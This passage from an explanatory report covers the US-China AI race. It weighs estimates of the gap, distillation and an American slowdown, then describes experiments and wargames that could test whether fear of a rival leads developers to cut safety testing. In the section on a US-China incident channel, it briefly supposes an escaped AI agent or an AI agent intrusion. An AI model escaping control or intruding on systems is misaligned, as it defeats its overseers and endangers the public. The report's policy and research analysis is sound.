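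Bessent predicted how China would respond to an American pause, but the United States has never offered a pause that would test his prediction. His second claim, that losing the lead would outweigh everything else, is a judgement about the stakes. Someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, a short delay might still be worthwhile even if China would not pause, provided its companies could not overtake American ones in that time.

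### How far behind is China?

The answer depends on the measure. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours, a December 2026 ChinaTalk article on the effects of an American slowdown, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Measure | United States compared with China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates of comparable models | About 7 months ahead on average | Models that companies have built but not released |
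| Artificial Analysis index of model ability, November 2026 | 65 points for the best model, against 47 | Abilities the index does not test |
| Computing power available to the top AI companies | About 16 times as much | How efficiently each company uses it |
| Production of AI computing power | About 50 times as much | Chips that China buys, rents or smuggles |
| Users of the leading chatbot | More than 760 million a week, against 380 million a month | People who run downloaded Chinese models |
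| Revenue of leading AI companies | About 10 times as much | The influence of models given away free |

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI range from three to nine months. Tom's Hardware reports that the higher figure reflects recent pressure on Chinese companies, including tighter limits on renting chips abroad. The apparent size of the gap also depends on the unit used. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap has narrowed to 2.7 percent. Percentage gaps shrink when both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test. A model that scores 95 percent is only 3 points behind one that scores 98, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

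American perceptions have changed faster than these figures. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Aqib Zakaria of the ChinaTalk podcast said in *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the US AI community was "a little bit afraid", after months in which American companies had been extending their lead. By late November, after new American releases and a change in the index's method, Moonshot's next model was 18 points behind the leader. A government that set its safety rules in response to each release would have had to change direction twice in a year.

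China may be stronger in using AI than in building the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting them to work sooner in factories, robots and weapons. The number of chatbot users and company revenue would not measure this advantage. If China could win through factories and drones, a few extra weeks of testing at an American laboratory would affect the outcome less than American policy on manufacturing and military purchasing.

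### Why no lead feels large enough

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that they wanted stricter controls on China because a longer lead would make them more comfortable with pacing. When she asked people there how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody gave her a clear answer. Amodei's position is also open-ended, since he wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible.

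Qian thinks this reflects anxiety more than measurement. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people look for another advantage that might soon put China ahead. She groups the advantages they usually cite into inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data) and its results (commercial success, the use of freely downloadable models, and the spread of AI through the economy).

She accepts, for instance, that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. She notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so companies in both countries train on largely the same web data. She also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American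 institutions in 2025.

The last figure covers people who had already moved, so it provides little evidence about new graduates who never leave China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more top researchers are staying there. Qian's conversations in Washington are also anecdotal evidence. Still, her main point holds, because an advantage in talent or electricity matters for a short slowdown only if China can use it to build better models before the slowdown ends.

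Wanting a longer lead can be reasonable, because each extra month gives some protection, particularly when nobody knows the true gap. But if officials promise to use the lead for safety work without saying when, they can keep postponing that work by treating every new lead as too small. If they decided in advance that they needed a lead of at least three months, they could use four months of a seven-month lead for testing.

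### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

Bessent's argument depends on Chinese companies keeping their pace if American ones slowed down. The December article in ChinaTalk challenges this, arguing that much of China's progress depends on learning from American models. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese companies can also copy proven techniques and buy training material more cheaply once American firms have finished with it. The article calls all this "drafting", after the cyclist's technique of saving energy by riding behind another rider.

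ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them. The estimate starts from the 7-month average gap, which the research group Epoch calculated from release dates. American companies have about 16 times the computing power. Based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months, as much as having four times as many chips would.

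The table uses this in a simple calculation of the American lead after a slowdown, assuming that China is 7 months behind now and would be 13.5 months behind on its own. A negative number means that China leads.

| Progress the US gives up | China keeps its speed regardless | China follows US models until its own research would do better | China cannot learn from US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 13.5 months |
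| 3 months | 4 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 9 months | −2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 months | −5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second column shows the common view in Washington. In the third, a slowdown doesn't reduce the US lead until it exceeds 6.5 months, because Chinese companies have less to copy. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two, since companies can copy others while doing their own research. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated AI research to shrink the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

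If American companies kept building models but released each one six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. The gap between the two sides' best released models might hardly change, but the gap between what they had built could grow. Delaying releases would therefore protect the American lead but would not slow the growth of dangerous abilities inside American laboratories.

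Several of the estimate's assumptions are uncertain. Release dates can mislead, and according to ChinaTalk, unreleased models add about two months to the American lead. The assumed value of distillation is based on little evidence. In one experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The improvement was large, but the experiment covered only a small model and one kind of task. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the same article, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a gap of only three to six months.

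The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies would not change their methods. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet reported that he thought copying would at best close the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. If a long American slowdown led other Chinese companies to do more original research, China might slow down less than the estimate suggests.

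American efforts to prevent copying could also weaken the mechanism. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that reduction lasted, China would fall further behind, but each month of American slowdown would then shorten the American lead by a month, as in the last column. Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned, so the longer lead would take time to appear.

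### The case for protecting the lead

Supporters of rapid AI development can accept the ChinaTalk estimate and still regard a slowdown as too dangerous. If officials think the second and third columns of the table are equally likely to be right, a six-month slowdown would leave an expected lead of 4 months, but the actual lead would be either 7 months or 1 month. A government responsible for national defence has reason to plan for the shorter lead.

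America's lead over China could also be smaller than it looks. Outsiders mostly measure publicly available Chinese models, and they could miss one that a company or the army kept secret. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, but that evidence concerns companies competing for customers. During the Cold War, American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb much later than it came. A thief who copied an American model's weights could also erase most of the lead in a day.

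Even a modest loss of the American lead could hurt the United States in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent. If China puts AI into weapons faster than the United States does, the military balance may depend on better American models. The lead can also help with safety, because it gives American defenders time to repair software flaws before China has a model that could exploit them. That time may be short, since 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as good as Mythos within months.

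These arguments are strong reasons to guard model weights, watch Chinese development closely and restrict chips, but weaker reasons to rush AI development. Moving faster doesn't prevent theft, and if an American laboratory neglects security in order to speed up, the model stolen from it may be a better one. Because the government can't be sure what secret projects exist, a long, irrevocable halt would be riskier than a short one that it could end if it found new evidence. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes ordinary safety rules from a halt, and argues that the rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt the American position.

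The supporters' best remaining argument is that if AI soon does most of the work of improving itself, a side that falls behind for a few months may never catch up. It would then be too late to correct a wrong estimate of China's dependence. But AI that improves itself would also make a mistake in an untested American system harder to reverse.

### Does China think it is in the same race?

China's official plans are ambitious but do not describe a rush to build superintelligence. The 2017 development plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and also called for laws and ethical standards. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The summary of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026)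 contrasts American development, driven by private investment, with Chinese state planning, and concludes that the idea of a race oversimplifies both countries' aims.

China also regulates AI in ways that delay its companies. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of this concerns political content, so the rules are better evidence that the Communist Party wants control than that it worries about catastrophic accidents. However, a voluntary safety framework that Chinese authorities backed in 2025 does discuss people losing control of AI. These measures suggest that the government doesn't put speed above everything, though they don't prove that it would accept limits on China's most capable models.

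When the United States approved sales of H200 chips to China, the Chinese government told the country's AI companies to hold off buying them, to protect its own chip industry. It would probably have accepted the chips if it thought the next few months would settle the contest, but it had good reason to refuse them if it feared long-term dependence on a hostile supplier.

Chinese commentators often describe American policy as an attempt to contain their country. In Global Times, which publishes the party's line, Qi quotes several who treat Amodei's call for pacing and the officials' refusal to pause as two versions of the same plan. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," says Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist. The article is evidence of what Beijing wants readers to believe, which may not be what its leaders think. Readers could easily believe this account, though, because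 Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and distillation in the same essay as his call for pacing.

*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an article from Fudan University, makes the more measured complaint that distillation is a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. A few days later, another article from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Academics at a Chinese state university cannot write entirely freely, so neither article establishes what officials say in private. Together they suggest that suspicion of American motives can coexist with interest in an agreement.

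The result resembles a security dilemma. Washington restricts chips to protect its lead, and Chinese leaders see that as a reason to make their own. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls protect the American lead for now but will reduce Washington's influence over time. Each government is also growing warier of sharing its technology. Thorbecke cites a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, shortly after Washington had briefly done the same.

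In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, because it discourages careful thought about safety, makes dialogue harder and may start the race it describes. They also saw dangers in a real race and in what the winner might do. The paper does not measure how much rhetoric changes policy. Events in 2026 only partly support its argument, since some of the officials who talked most about beating China were also negotiating with it.

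### A channel for accidents

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Like the Cold War hotline, the incident channel weakens neither side much. It could prevent a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

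The governments had not announced important details of the talks. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash would call for different experts. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in the same article that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A government that believes it is ahead may therefore be willing to talk to its rival but still unwilling to slow down.

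According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA notes that no written statement included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify compliance with the new understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes, or how much human involvement would be enough.

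On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced AI chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing attributes the new limits to divisions within the administration, which gives it a reason to stay close to Trump himself.

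Sky News Arabia reported at the start of December 2026 that Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

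## How can researchers test whether such beliefs cause overreaction?

Leaders who feared a rival usually had other reasons to hurry, such as revenue, an election or the wish to be first. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers have to compare people who fear a rival with similar people who don't. They also need a standard for how much caution would have been reasonable, because taking more risk against a dangerous rival may be sensible. Several experiments make this comparison, but few include such a standard.

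### A race between paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a game designed to resemble an AI race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also earned more points straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

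Unsafe moves also raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings from the race. A winner who never played safe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group. A winner who played safe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none. The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their move.

| Maximum risk | Both play safe | Both play unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
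|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing unsafe earns more than always playing safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 percent, a player does better by making the same choice as the rival, so two players who distrust each other can end up with 27 points each instead of 59. At 90 percent, the best reply to an unsafe rival is to play safe once and then copy the rival's moves, which leaves the player half a step behind, with about 17 points and no risk of a setback.

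In a plan registered in advance, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe moves 56 percent of the time. The researchers then added the 10 percent group, whose players did so 64 percent of the time. But they had recruited the three groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the new group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

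The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player's odds of choosing an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.64). This would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to 65 percent. The estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves and were about level in the race. In the kind of model that Domingos and Han had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more prone to unsafe play than others, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

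The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, because the effect of a player's position depended on that player's own last move. When the opponent had just played safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 21 percent for players who had also played safe, but raised them by about 23 percent for players who had played unsafe. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, but the reduction is significant only when the analysis also accounts for how each player began the race.

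Players in this game could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than their opponents, so a player's position depended on both players' past choices. Someone who was ahead and still making unsafe moves may have been taking risks out of habit, not because they were ahead. Researchers could separate the effect of position from that of habit by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

The experiment does not isolate fear of a rival either. Every player had a rival, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk. Domingos and Han did not measure fear or vary what players believed about an opponent's intentions. A player who answers one unsafe move with another may fear losing, may be retaliating, or may expect the opponent to keep playing unsafe. In that last case, the table shows that unsafe play can be the better choice. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the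 risk, whereas an AI accident can harm others.

### Striking first

Simunovic and colleagues (2013) came closer to isolating fear in *Preemptive strike*. Two people each started with some money and a button. Pressing the button cost the presser a little money, cost the opponent much more, and stopped the opponent from pressing. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. In this version, 50 percent of participants pressed the button, compared with 4 percent in a version where the opponent had no button. Spite could have motivated people in both versions, so the difference suggests that people attacked because they feared an attack.

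These attacks may not have been overreactions. Suppose a player loses 100 points by pressing the button and 1,000 by being attacked. The player should then press if the opponent is more than 10 percent likely to attack. If half of all opponents attack, a player who waits loses 500 points on average, so the fear is accurate and pressing is reasonable. The game still shows that fear can leave both players worse off than if neither had a button, but researchers would have to ask players how likely they thought an attack was before calling any of them mistaken.

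The opponent's identity has had less influence than one might expect. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 participants and again found that fear, but not spite, led to attacks. In the original study, people attacked members of their own group as often as members of another, but the groups were trivial ones created by the researchers. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* used a more meaningful difference in a related game with 1,153 Japanese participants, and found no significant increase in defensive behaviour towards an immigrant opponent. National rivalry may matter more. When 320 students from the United States, China and Japan played, the Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots.

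The loss in these games is painful but temporary, whereas Abbink (2019) studied a laboratory arms race with something closer to an existential loss. In each round, both players could buy weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike, which destroyed almost all of the other player's ability to earn and all of their ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade between the players made confrontation less likely but did not necessarily prevent a costly arms race. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, which gives some support to the race models in which openness can be dangerous.

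A first strike is still a poor stand-in for skipping a safety test, because it harms the opponent and makes the attacker safer. A laboratory that releases an untested model may endanger itself as well as its rival and the public. Researchers could adapt the game by giving players a defence that also creates a small chance that everyone, including people who are not playing, loses their money.

### Simulations with officials and experts

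Role-playing exercises can include people who know how governments and laboratories work. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams act out the development of AI over several years. It concludes that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that teams found it hard to reconcile corporate and national interests.

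The evidence for these conclusions is largely what three senior facilitators, who had also run the games, remembered and thought important. No group of teams played against a rival they believed to be friendly or far behind, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from fear.

The organisers' assumptions also affect what happens. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The team's decision is evidence of how experienced people might act, but the greater risk of invasion reflects only what the moderator believed.

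*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during an imagined AI crisis. Repeating one scenario makes the runs easier to compare, but four runs are too few to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the participants' personalities.

Organisers could turn such exercises into experiments with little extra work. Before each game, they could choose at random whether a team's intelligence briefing describes the rival as two months or two years behind, and keep everything else the same. They would then count the tests each team skipped. Even with 43 games split between the two briefings, they could reliably detect only a large difference, so several organisations would need to use the same briefings and scoring and combine their results.

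### Telling people there is a race

Survey experiments can reach far more people. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment with 2,000 American adults. Some read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a control group read none of these. All then said whether they supported more spending on military AI and whether they supported cooperation with China.

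The message about staying ahead did little to change either answer. One of the two warnings reduced agreement with military spending by 27 percent, and the other had little effect. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", so the experiment measured only the effect of adding another argument. The results therefore don't establish that talk of a race has less influence than its critics fear. To test the race framing itself, researchers would need a group that never reads about a race.

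News about what other countries are building seems to have more effect. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested a similar idea in an experiment with 2,500 Americans, and those who learned that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of the weapons.

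Learning that allies were developing the weapons also increased support. An ally's weapons are not much of a threat, so fear cannot explain this increase. People may have concluded that the weapons must work, or that building them had become normal. Researchers could easily have mistaken these effects for fear if they had told people only about rivals. Learning about competition did not change support for international limits, so people who want to match a rival's weapons may still welcome an agreement that restricts both sides.

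Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of enemy had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did. Both enemies were hostile, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people respond differently to a hostile rival than to a neutral one.

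Ordinary polls can't replace these experiments because the answers depend so much on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The same person could give both answers. In the 2018 survey, people's views on military spending had almost no correlation with their views on cooperation (−0.05).

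### Who can stand in for a leader?

Students are cheap to recruit, and experiments with them can show whether a mechanism exists at all. If half of them attack someone who has done nothing, researchers have reason to check whether officials do the same. But a student stands to lose only a few dollars, and has no board to answer to and no staff who might object. Students also usually decide alone, while laboratories and governments decide in groups. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this last problem by having individuals and three-person groups play the first-strike game in every combination.

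A survey of the public can directly measure voters' fear of China, which can affect what politicians are willing to regulate. But it cannot measure how long a laboratory's executives would test a model, since most respondents have never had to choose between a deadline and a safety check. In 2016, researchers asked both experts and the public about using force for CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. A similar comparison for AI would help show when the public's answers are a fair guide to those of experts.

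Language models are the cheapest participants, but the least reliable substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared leading models with human players in idealised AI races. The models differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to their own position. Some could recall the rules without keeping track of the game, and rewording the same information could change how they played later. These findings are exploratory, but they show that 1,000 runs of one model can't be treated as 1,000 people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), researchers asked a model to imitate a human team in an imagined crisis over Taiwan. Even when told to behave as people would, it behaved differently from human experts.

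An AI model may be more useful as the rival. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI system that played a hostile state in a wargame about NATO and the Arctic. Researchers could use such a system to give many participants similar opponents. But if small changes in wording alter its behaviour, a fixed script would make the comparison fairer.

The best participants would be people who make similar decisions but don't run a major laboratory, such as release managers, safety staff, regulators and former officials. There are enough of them for an experiment, and they understand what skipping a test means. But they may guess what the researchers hope to find, so researchers should compare their answers with their decisions in past releases.

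### A design that can detect overreaction

Suppose researchers ask release managers how many weeks they would test a new model. Every manager reads the same description of the model and its risks, but the researchers randomly vary what they say about a rival. The rival is either close to finishing its own model or a long way off, and it either plans to shut competitors out of the market permanently or has no such plan. The second column of this table gives invented results.

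| Rival | Average testing chosen | Testing their values imply, case A | Testing their values imply, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and neutral | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Close and neutral | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Distant and hostile | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Close and hostile | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

A close rival shortens testing by 2 weeks if it is neutral and by 4 weeks if it is hostile. The interaction is the difference between these effects, (3 − 7) − (8 − 10) = −2 weeks, so closeness and hostility together shorten testing by 2 weeks more than the sum of their separate effects.

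To decide whether 3 weeks is too short, the researchers need to know how much testing the managers' own goals would justify. Before describing any rival, they could ask each manager how bad it would be for the company to lose its market permanently, compared with a serious accident. They would then combine the answer with the probabilities in the description. Suppose the fifth week of testing prevents 1.2 points of expected harm from accidents and the sixth prevents 0.9, while each week of delay adds 1 point of expected harm from losing the market. A manager with these values should stop after five weeks. If five weeks is the average result for the close and hostile rival, choosing 3 weeks is an overreaction of 2 weeks.

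The interaction and the overreaction are both 2 weeks here, but they measure different things. In case A, the managers' values imply no interaction, so the one they showed is entirely due to overreaction. In case B, their values imply the same interaction of −2 weeks, because a hostile rival really is more dangerous when it is close. They still overreact, by 1 week in each of the middle rows and 2 weeks in the last. Researchers could not distinguish these cases from the interaction alone.

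Researchers should ask managers about their values before describing the rival, because fear could change the answers. A manager who has just read about a hostile rival may exaggerate how bad losing would be, which would make a short test look consistent with her goals. After managers read the description, researchers should ask what they believe about the rival. If the word "hostile" leads them to assume that the rival is also more capable, the experiment has changed two beliefs, not just one. The answers also help distinguish managers who misread the evidence, and so need better information, from those who estimate the threat correctly but still test for too short a time, and so need a different remedy.

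Averages can also hide the problem. An average of 3 weeks could mean that every manager chose 3, or that half chose 5 and half chose 1. If everyone's values implied 5 weeks, half the managers in the second case would be deciding well and half would be overreacting by 4 weeks. The researchers should therefore calculate the difference for each person before averaging.

This design needs a large sample. If the standard deviation among managers facing the same rival is 4 weeks, the researchers would need about 125 people in each group, or 500 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 2 weeks. With only 25 in each group, an estimate of −2 weeks would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about −5 to +1 weeks, which is consistent with a large effect or none. Asking each manager about all four rivals in random order would reduce the number needed but make the purpose of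 the study easier to guess.

### Correcting what people believe

Researchers can also change real beliefs by giving people accurate information. Many Americans hold beliefs that such information could change. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June, three times as many named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States, although comparisons of released models put American companies about seven months ahead. In 2019, GovAI's researchers called for experiments that use factual information about both countries' abilities.

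In such an experiment, half of the participants would read the best available estimate of the gap, and the other half would read an equally long passage of unrelated facts. Suppose the estimate leads 40 percent of its readers to conclude that China is further behind than they had thought, and its readers as a whole recommend an average of 0.8 weeks more testing than the other group. If the estimate affects recommendations only by changing that belief, the readers who changed their minds must have added 2 weeks on average (0.8 divided by 0.4).

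That condition may not hold, because people may take a reassuring fact as a hint that the researchers favour caution. Researchers can check this by looking at participants who had thought China was further behind than it is. The same estimate should lead them to recommend less testing. If they recommend more, they are probably responding to the hint.

Executives' beliefs are harder to correct because executives already know the published figures and may have private ones. An experiment with them could focus on questions that public comparisons do not cover, such as how often rivals have released models on the dates they announced. Researchers should ask about the executives' beliefs again a few months later, since a correction that fades before the next release would not make that release safer.

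### Sudden shocks

Researchers could study an event that changed many people's beliefs at once, such as DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, which alarmed investors and officials within about a week. But simply comparing testing before and after the release would be misleading, because American laboratories had been speeding up for other reasons.

A better method is to compare products that R1 threatened with products that it did not. Suppose a laboratory tested its chatbots and its speech-recognition systems for 8 weeks each before R1's release, but afterwards tested chatbots for 5 weeks and speech systems for 7. Researchers would estimate that chatbot testing would have fallen by 1 week anyway, as it did for speech systems, and attribute the other 2 weeks of its 3-week fall to R1. This assumes that testing for the two products would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which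 they can check against earlier years.

Even then, the 2-week change would include effects of R1 that had nothing to do with fear. DeepSeek published its methods, so other laboratories could use them to build similar models faster. Customers could also demand lower prices. If a laboratory used these methods and tested the resulting models differently, its schedule would have changed even if nobody there feared China. With so few leading laboratories, one company's unrelated decision could also account for much of the average change.

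The most informative event to study would be one that changed beliefs about a rival without changing the rival. The American intelligence estimate of September 1961 was close to this, because it lowered the estimated size of the Soviet missile force when the force itself had not shrunk. A smaller example in AI occurs when the organisation behind a popular index changes its scoring method, and a Chinese model appears to fall further behind without having changed. Researchers could check whether laboratories or officials responded to the new score, although experts who understood the change would have no reason to.

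### Private documents and public speeches

Leaders' speeches are less reliable evidence of their beliefs than private documents, particularly when naming a rival helps them get what they want. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

The decision may also come before the stated fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians use the race with China as a tool against regulation, and cites Senator Ted Cruz, who contrasted beating China through innovation with burdening developers with European-style rules. Politicians who already opposed such rules would have a reason to mention China whether or not they feared it, so opponents of regulation would talk about China more often even if fear had changed nobody's mind. Surveys have the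 same problem. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, people who perceived more competition also supported AI weapons more, but supporters of the weapons may notice competition more. Only the experimental half of that study shows that news of competition can raise support.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing what the same person said in public and in private, and by arranging both by date. They could remove any mention of the eventual decision from internal messages and ask two readers to rate independently how threatened the writer seemed. If the ratings rise before the laboratory shortens its tests, fear may have contributed. If they rise only when the laboratory has to defend the decision, fear is more likely a justification.

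Private messages can be strategic too, since employees may exaggerate a rival to win a larger budget. The documents that become public are also a biased sample, because a firm that was equally frightened but kept its safety tests may never have to release its emails. Researchers need documents from firms like that as well, which they might get by promising confidentiality.

### Matched cases

Researchers can use matching, which compares safety decisions made in similar circumstances except for the perceived threat. For example, two laboratories might have similar models, funding and legal duties, but only one might believe that a rival is about to overtake it. Researchers have to choose the pairs before looking at the safety decisions, or they may unconsciously select pairs that fit their theory.

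It is especially important to compare laboratories whose models are similarly capable. A laboratory often feels most threatened just as its own model becomes good enough to compete, and a more capable model may need more testing or attract more customers. If the threatened laboratory tests for 6 weeks and the other for 8, the difference could be due to the models rather than fear. Comparing two releases by the same laboratory keeps its culture constant, but its technology may have changed in between.

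Matching shows less when there are few pairs to compare. If fear had no effect, the more frightened laboratory would still test for less time in about half of the pairs. The chance that every pair would fit the theory by luck is then about one in eight with three pairs, and one in 32 with five. The AI industry may not have five well-matched pairs, so researchers could add cases from aviation, medicine or self-driving cars, but the cases would then be less alike.

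Researchers could study these decisions as they happen instead of waiting for old documents to become public. Each month, evaluators inside a laboratory could record its planned tests and its leaders' estimates of each rival, then seal the record. When a rival released a stronger model, the evaluators could compare the tests the laboratory ran with the ones it had planned, and the leaders' estimates with the evidence available when they made them. Leaders who knew about the record might be more careful than usual. That would weaken the experiment but suggest that keeping such records is a useful safeguard.
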